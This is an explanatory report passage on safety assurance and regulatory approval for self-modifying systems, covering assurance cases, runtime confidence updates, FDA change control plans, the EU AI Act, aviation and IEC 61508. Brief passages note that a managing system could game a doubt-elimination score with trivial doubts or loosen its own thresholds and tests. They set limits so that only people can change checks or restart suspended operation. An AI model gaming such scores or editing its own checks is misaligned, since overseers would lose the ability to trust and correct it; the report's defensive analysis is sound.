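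Another weakness of Diemert and Weber's design is that the monitoring restarts whenever the managing system installs a new network. A heater that changed networks every 50 minutes could spend almost a minute near the limit between changes and never reach the threshold. Engineers should therefore keep a second count that does not reset when the network changes.

A reset deals with the controller, but the assurance case is still weaker than before. The network passed the simulation test and still ran too close to the limit, which is evidence against the sub-claim that the test rejects almost all unsafe networks. The heater should stop installing new networks until engineers find out why this one passed.

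#### Deriving indicators from the claims

Engineers could measure hundreds of things, so they need a way to choose. Laxman and colleagues start with the claims that experts are least sure about. For each of the lowest claims in the tree, an expert gives two scores from 0 to 1. The decision score runs from rejection to acceptance, and the confidence score reflects how much information the expert has. Simple formulas turn these into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

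- belief = (confidence − 1) / 2 + decision
- disbelief = (confidence + 1) / 2 − decision
- uncertainty = 1 − confidence

They applied this to a system that steers a car through roadworks. For the claim that the car detects objects early enough, the decision was 0.5 and the confidence 0.6, which gives a belief of 0.3, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4. Three of the five lowest-level claims exceeded the permitted uncertainty of 0.2. The researchers then raised doubts about these claims and tried to answer them. They defined an indicator wherever they could answer a doubt only with data from the road. The four indicators include how often the car first detects an object too late and how often it starts emergency braking without having identified the situation. The researchers have not yet collected field data for them.

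The method also multiplies beliefs up the tree to combine the scores. This gave the top claim a belief of 0.017, although the experts had not leaned towards rejecting any of the five lowest claims. Such a figure reflects the multiplication more than the car, so the scores are better for finding weak claims than for deciding whether to deploy.

The doubts in the heater's case lead to indicators in the same way. The thresholds here are illustrations:

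| Doubt that tests cannot settle | Indicator and threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Limescale has made the simulator inaccurate | Average error in forecast peak above 2 °C over 50 setpoint changes | Install no new networks |
| The flow can fall faster than in the simulations | One drop steeper than any that engineers simulated | Restore the factory controller and add the scenario |
| The thermometer reads low | The two thermometers differ by more than 1 °C for a minute | Turn off the heating and call a technician |
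| The controller runs too close to the limit | More than 60 seconds above 85.5 °C in an hour | Reset the controller and investigate the test |

### Updating confidence at run time

An indicator that only raises alarms makes no use of the months in which nothing goes wrong. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, let good results raise confidence in a claim slowly and bad ones reduce it at once. Subjective logic, the mathematics they use, divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r good results and s bad ones,

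b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 represents initial ignorance, and matters less as results accumulate.

Suppose the heater's network has had 96 good setpoint changes and 2 in which the water came too close to the limit. The opinion is b = 0.96, d = 0.02 and u = 0.02. The heater reviews its record after every ten changes. If the next ten are all good, the totals become 106 and 2, and belief rises to 0.964.

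If one of the ten is bad, the update has two steps. First, the heater adds the new results to the old ones. The totals are 105 and 3, so b = 0.955, d = 0.027 and u = 0.018. The second step is a penalty, using an operation from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. It moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the latest batch taken alone. For nine good results and one bad one, that disbelief is 1/12. If the operation is a simple multiplication,

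b = 0.955 × (1 − 1/12) = 0.875, and d = 0.107.

One bad result has reduced belief from 0.96 to 0.875, whereas counting alone would have reduced it only to 0.955. It would take about 234 good changes in a row to bring belief back to 0.96, or over three weeks at ten changes a day, compared with 15 good changes under counting alone.

This caution is deliberate, but it means the result is not a probability of failure. It also depends on the batch size. One bad result in a batch of 100 would remove about 1% of the belief instead of 8%, so engineers must fix the batch size before they see the data.

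Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that detects traffic cones. Confidence dropped when the detector missed cones and then recovered slowly, as they intended. But the choice of indicator matters more than the mathematics. In their test, a video frame counted as bad only if the detector missed at least half the cones in range. The claim concerned a detector that had found 95.7% of the cones in earlier tests, yet confidence in it would have kept rising even if the detector had missed 40% of the cones in every frame. Frames with no cones in range also counted as good, so an empty road would have raised confidence too. The test also relied on the simulator's record of where every cone was, and a car on a real road has no such record.

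Engineers should count a change to the heater's setpoint as evidence only if it could have revealed a problem. A hundred changes from 40 °C to 45 °C are not evidence about whether the heater overshoots near 90 °C.

### Can a system fairly argue for its own safety?

#### Confirmation bias

People who write assurance cases tend to look for evidence that they are right. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, regard vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence against this bias. Even without this bias, a managing system can produce a one-sided record, because it collects data only from the configurations it selected and the conditions it encountered.

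*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends asking how well the same evidence would support the opposite claim. Suppose the heater records 3,000 good setpoint changes in fast-flowing water. A heater that was dangerous only in slow water would have produced the same record, so the 3,000 results are no evidence that this heater is safe in slow water. A managing system can make this comparison for the doubts on its list, but someone else has to think of the doubts missing from it.

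The share of doubts that engineers have eliminated, which Laxman and colleagues describe as a measure of confidence, can be misleading. If engineers have answered one of two serious doubts, the score is 1/2. If they then add eight trivial doubts and answer them all, the score rises to 9/10 with the serious doubt still open. A system rewarded for a high score could learn to add trivial doubts and answer them, so reviewers should look at the remaining doubts and ignore the score.

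Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, also warn that poor records let people game an audit. They used a review of 46 papers to draw up 16 criteria for documenting a doubt, and turned the criteria into a standard card. A card for the limescale doubt would list who raised it, the simulator version, and the water hardness it applies to. It would also record the tests that answered the doubt, the remaining risk, and what should reopen it, such as selling the heater in a region with harder water. The researchers filled in cards for two systems, but have not yet studied whether cards help reviewers find more mistakes.

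#### Stale assumptions

A claim in an assurance case can become false even if the case stays the same. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) lists model drift as a source of uncertainty, because a model of the system goes out of date as the system adapts. Indicators catch some of this, but Gohar and colleagues point out that monitoring frameworks depend on triggers that people specify in advance. These frameworks can therefore miss changes that nobody anticipated.

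Giving evidence an expiry date guards against changes that nobody foresaw. The comparison between the simulator and real heaters might expire after a year, or sooner if the manufacturer changes a part. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest a gradual version, in which uncertainty grows when no new evidence arrives. If the heater halves its old counts of 96 good results and 2 bad ones, uncertainty rises from 0.02 to 0.04. Engineers also have to decide what the system does on the expiry date, because the heater can return to its factory controller but a pacemaker must keep pacing.

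#### Evidence that nobody reads

A thousand heaters that each change once a week produce 52,000 versions of the case a year. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 8,600 hours, or about a year of full-time work for five people. Most will go unread, and an error in the template will appear in every version.

The nuclear robot shows how such an error could arise. One of its formal requirements is supposed to guarantee that a radiation warning always makes the robot switch to its slower mode, but the formula requires only that a warning and the slower mode occur together at some point. A robot that failed to slow down at its first warning but did so at its second could satisfy it. A separate specification does match every radiation reading to the correct speed, so the mistake need not make the robot unsafe. But the software tool automatically turns each formula into a claim,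 and a reader who saw only the description and a positive result would wrongly believe the checker had shown that a warning always triggers the slower mode.

People can realistically read the template, every version that triggers an indicator, and a random sample of the rest carefully. If they check 300 randomly chosen versions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain an error they would have noticed. The reviewers should not work for the team that wrote the template. Lee and colleagues divide the work similarly, with the developer's software building the case, a government body or accredited third party validating it, and a registry keeping the approved versions. Weyns and colleagues add that the tools that produce the evidence, such as model checkers, also need assurance.

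#### What the system may do to its own case

With these safeguards, a system can reasonably maintain part of its own case. It can insert test results into places that people prepared, report new doubts and lower its confidence. Only people should be able to dismiss a doubt, loosen a threshold, extend an expiry date or rewrite a claim. Under these limits, a faulty managing system could still waste engineers' time by making the case look worse than it should, but it would have to produce false evidence to make the case look better. The measurements and test results should therefore come from components that it cannot alter.

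Weyns and colleagues also require the system to finish updating the argument before it does anything the old argument did not cover. The heater should therefore complete row 4 before it starts a new network.

### Who decides to suspend operation

The decision depends on how quickly harm could follow. If the water is about to become dangerous, an independent cut-off should act by itself, because nobody has time to consult an assurance case. If an indicator passes its threshold, the managing system should stop adapting immediately, because running a tested controller for another day usually does little harm.

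People should decide whether to take a heater, or a whole fleet, out of service. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues expect fleet operators and safety managers to watch the live indicators, and auditors to review summaries and records of past decisions. They suggest acting only when a fall in confidence has lasted for a set time, to avoid switching back and forth. That delay is sensible for a slow drift in forecast errors, but it would be reckless after water at 93 °C has come out of a tap.

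The manufacturer should name one safety manager who can suspend the fleet without asking the people responsible for sales or the managing system. Any operator should be able to turn off a single heater. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and should require approval from a reviewer who did not design the failed change. A Mars rover has to apply rules that people wrote before launch, at least until a message from Earth arrives. Those rules can let it suspend its own adaptations at any time, but it should resume them only after passing tests it cannot edit.

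## Getting approval from regulators

In many industries, a regulator has to accept a system before anyone can use it, even though an assurance case may already have convinced the manufacturer. Approval traditionally covers one version, and the manufacturer applies again before making a significant change. That is unworkable for a system that changes every week. Medical device regulators have done the most to solve this problem, by approving some later changes in advance, along with the original product. Aviation and industrial safety specialists still mostly expect a fixed system.

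### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In December 2022, the US Congress added predetermined change control plans to medical device law. Such a plan lists changes that would normally need a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan exactly.

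The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. It has the same main content as the FDA's December 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the three parts of a plan:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a few specific changes, with a reason for each. It might retrain the software on new data to make it more accurate, make it work with another camera, or tune it for a particular group of patients.
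- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks beforehand.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The protocol determines which new versions can be released, and the FDA reviews it before any of them exist. If a version fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and withhold the change. It can repeat the test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

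#### A patient monitor that gives fewer false alarms

In February 2020, the FDA authorised an early device with such a plan, Caption Guidance, which is software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's guidance on these plans illustrates the process with imaginary devices. One monitors signals such as blood pressure in intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan is to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without letting its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, fall by more than a stated margin.

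With invented figures, suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer collects new patient records, retrains the software on some of them, and keeps the rest away from the developers for the final test. The new version gives far fewer false alarms and also detects 90% of the emergencies in the test. If the test contains 300 emergencies, the lower 95% confidence limit for its sensitivity is

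0.90 − 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) ≈ 0.872.

This limit is below the required 0.88, so the new version fails even though it seems just as sensitive as the old one. With 1,000 emergencies, the limit would be 0.884 and the new version would pass. The manufacturer could then update the instructions, tell users about the change and release the new version.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline in performance. Without it, ten updates could each lose 1.5 percentage points of sensitivity and stay within the allowed margin, while total sensitivity fell from 90% to 75%. The agency also asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about reused test data.

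In the FDA's example, retraining can also give the monitor an unexpected ability to predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan doesn't include the claim or a way to test it. The requirement delays a feature that could save lives, but evidence that the monitor can detect an emergency does not show that it can reliably predict one.

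#### Automatic and local changes

A plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency promises only to consider such plans. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can do, and discuss them with the agency before applying. In all six of its worked examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the changes, so manufacturers have little guidance on what evidence would justify letting a device update itself.

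Devices at different hospitals or for different patients can also change in different ways. The plan has to explain which local conditions justify a change and how often changes will happen. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular disorder and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies.

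Local changes, made for a single hospital or patient, may suit patients better, but they divide the operating record among many versions, as happens with heaters that adapt separately. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from several countries. According to its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), some jurisdictions may not allow local changes, and some may not accept these plans at all.

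#### What still needs a new application

Under the US guidance, a manufacturer will usually need a new application if:

- it wants to make a significant change that is missing from the plan
- it makes a listed change but cannot follow the protocol, for example because it has to use a different method to decide the correct answer for each test case
- the change gives the device a new purpose, such as letting patients use a skin-lesion tool designed for doctors
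- it wants to change the plan itself.

The last rule means that a device could retrain itself under an authorised plan but could not control the test it must pass or lower the pass mark.

Another rule prevents standards from slipping from one product to the next. Many US devices reach the market because they are similar enough to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new one must be similar enough to the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

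### The consultation on generative AI devices

Change control plans work best when the manufacturer can list the changes and test each one. This is harder for a device built on generative AI, because it can produce open-ended answers and may depend on a model that another company controls. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper does not change the rules for approval.

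According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to regulating generative AI medical devices. Its risk framework has two dimensions: how independently the device acts, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports both dimensions but asks for refinements. The Chamber, which represents businesses, warns that a poorly judged framework could delay useful products and discourage investment.

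Healthcare providers are more concerned about who is responsible when something goes wrong. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, because those companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes some legal experts' doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

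Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would help with devices that depend on another company's model. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA information that the agency would keep confidential. The FDA could then assess the model without the developer revealing trade secrets to the device manufacturer. This would help with a self-modifying device only if the developer updated the information whenever the model changed.

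Self-modification can also make a device's scores on the two dimensions of risk out of date. For example, a device that drafts advice for a doctor to check would score low for independence, but that score would be too low if the device later gave itself permission to order tests. Regulators would therefore need to rate everything the device could become under its permitted changes, as well as its current version.

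### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after sale. The provider must assess such a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. An unplanned change is substantial if it affects whether the system meets the requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose.

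Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if a hospital alarm goes off too rarely for one group of patients, staff record fewer emergencies in that group, and the system learns from those records that the group is at low risk. The provider must eliminate this danger or reduce it as far as possible.

The original Act was to apply these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Manufacturers therefore need to check the amended text of the Act before planning an application.

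### Aviation

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing the first aviation standard for machine learning. Their committee described the draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they enter service. The committee excluded learning in operation to limit risk.

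The draft standard also limits how much can depend on a model. Aviation engineers grade components from A, the most critical, to E, by the harm their failure could cause. They cannot use the standard for anything more critical than level C, where a failure might greatly increase the crew's workload but would not be expected to destroy the aircraft. A learned version of the X-15's adaptive flight controller would therefore be too critical for the standard, even if it stopped learning before take-off.

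The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is qualified if and only if it is correct. A model that learns in flight does not fit this scheme, because the version that engineers qualified would no longer be running.

The committee originally aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish a study in June 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. That study may not lead to approval of systems that learn in flight, since engineers can train a reinforcement learning system in a simulator and freeze it before use.

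Aviation authorities make the same distinction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them, but not online learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing and need other methods of assurance. Aircraft can still adapt by switching between separately certified control laws, because engineers examine every law before the aircraft flies.

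### Industrial control

The table sets IEC 61508's advice on dynamic reconfiguration beside the failure rates that each grade permits for functions in continuous use. It follows the standard's 2010 edition:

| Grade | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Dynamic reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No recommendation for or against |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Not recommended |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Not recommended |
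| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Not recommended |

Engineers may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees. The entry covers only moving functions from failed hardware to working hardware. It does not directly address whether a controller may change its own gains, so an assessor would have to judge that case.

Manufacturers can avoid the question by keeping adaptation out of the safety function. The standard allows an ordinary control system to stay outside the safety system if the manufacturer does not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours. The heater's managing system has an estimated limit of 0.000012 dangerous overshoots an hour, or 1.2 per 100,000 hours. This is just above the threshold, so the manufacturer could treat the managing system as ordinary equipment and certify only the independent temperature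 monitor. If the manufacturer claimed a rate below the threshold, the managing system would have to meet the standard too.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess any component that performs a safety function and whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and range of movement.

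### How the approaches compare

The table compares them using Diemert and Weber's four types of adaptation, which range from changes that cannot affect safety (Type 0) to options that engineers did not define (Type III). Regulators do not use these types, so the match is approximate.

| Approach | Adaptation it can admit | Who has to show that changes are safe |
|---|---|---|
| US change control plan | Types 0 to II, and a limited form of Type III | The manufacturer, using a method that the FDA has reviewed |
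| EU AI Act | The same types, if the provider determined the changes in advance | The provider, with an independent body for some products |
| Draft aviation standard | None by learning in operation; other rules allow switching between certified control laws | The company seeking certification |
| IEC 61508 | Type 0; other types in a safety function need a case that satisfies the assessor | The manufacturer |

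The company bears the burden of proof in every case, and the approaches differ mainly in when it has to meet that burden. An aviation company has to finish proving its case before the model enters service. Under a change control plan, the company proves beforehand that its method is sound, then produces evidence for each new version.

None of these approaches gives a system general permission to invent new kinds of change while it runs. The US plans come closest, because the FDA authorises a process for producing and testing new neural networks before anyone knows exactly what those networks will contain. If the water heater were a medical device, its plan might allow the managing system to retrain the neural controller within a fixed size and install any network that passed the test, but the system could not decide to use a new kind of sensor. An agent that rewrites its own method of improvement,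 as the hyperagents did, would also be outside any plan that specified the method.

### Do strict rules make people safer?

The argument for strict approval rules is that no one can yet establish much about systems that change themselves. Self-models are often overconfident, the gates that screen changes let some unsafe ones through, and a system's operating record becomes much weaker evidence once the system changes. If the version is frozen, investigators at least know what was running when an accident happened. Companies also have a commercial reason to judge their own updates favourably, and a regulator that approves a bad updating process may expose every user to bad updates.

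Strict rules can also block a system that would have hurt fewer people. IMDRF acknowledges that traditional reviews can delay important updates to medical software. Without updates, a device may become less accurate as patients, hospitals or sensors change. This harm is easy to miss because nobody investigates the lack of an update.

A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a frozen heater overshoots dangerously once in 10,000 setpoint changes because of limescale. An adaptive one does so once in 50,000, except that in a share p of heaters a bad update has raised the rate to one in 1,000. The average rate for the adaptive heaters is

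(1 − p) × 0.00002 + p × 0.001.

Adaptive heaters are safer on average than frozen ones if p is below about 8%. At 1%, they have less than a third as many dangerous overshoots as the frozen heaters, and at 10% they have more. A regulator who bans adaptation is assuming that p is too high or that nobody can estimate it. The second assumption is reasonable today for most high-stakes machines, but a permanent ban would prevent anyone from collecting the evidence needed to estimate p.

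Even if self-updating heaters were safer on average, a regulator could reasonably demand an independent cut-off before approving them. People whose heaters updated badly would face ten times the risk of people whose heaters ran frozen software, and they would not have chosen that risk.

Manufacturers can collect some of the evidence without putting anyone at risk by selling a frozen version whose managing system proposes changes but never installs them. Engineers would run each proposal through the gate and then through a longer audit, and count how many unsafe ones the gate accepted. This would show how the process performs on data from real water supplies or patients, but it would miss effects that appear only when an installed change influences the next round of data.

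The manufacturer could then apply for a limited set of automatic changes. IMDRF suggests that companies worried about a delayed launch can submit a change control plan with their first application for a change, instead of with the application for the original product. Waiting would also give the regulator a record of the changes a self-modifying system would have made.
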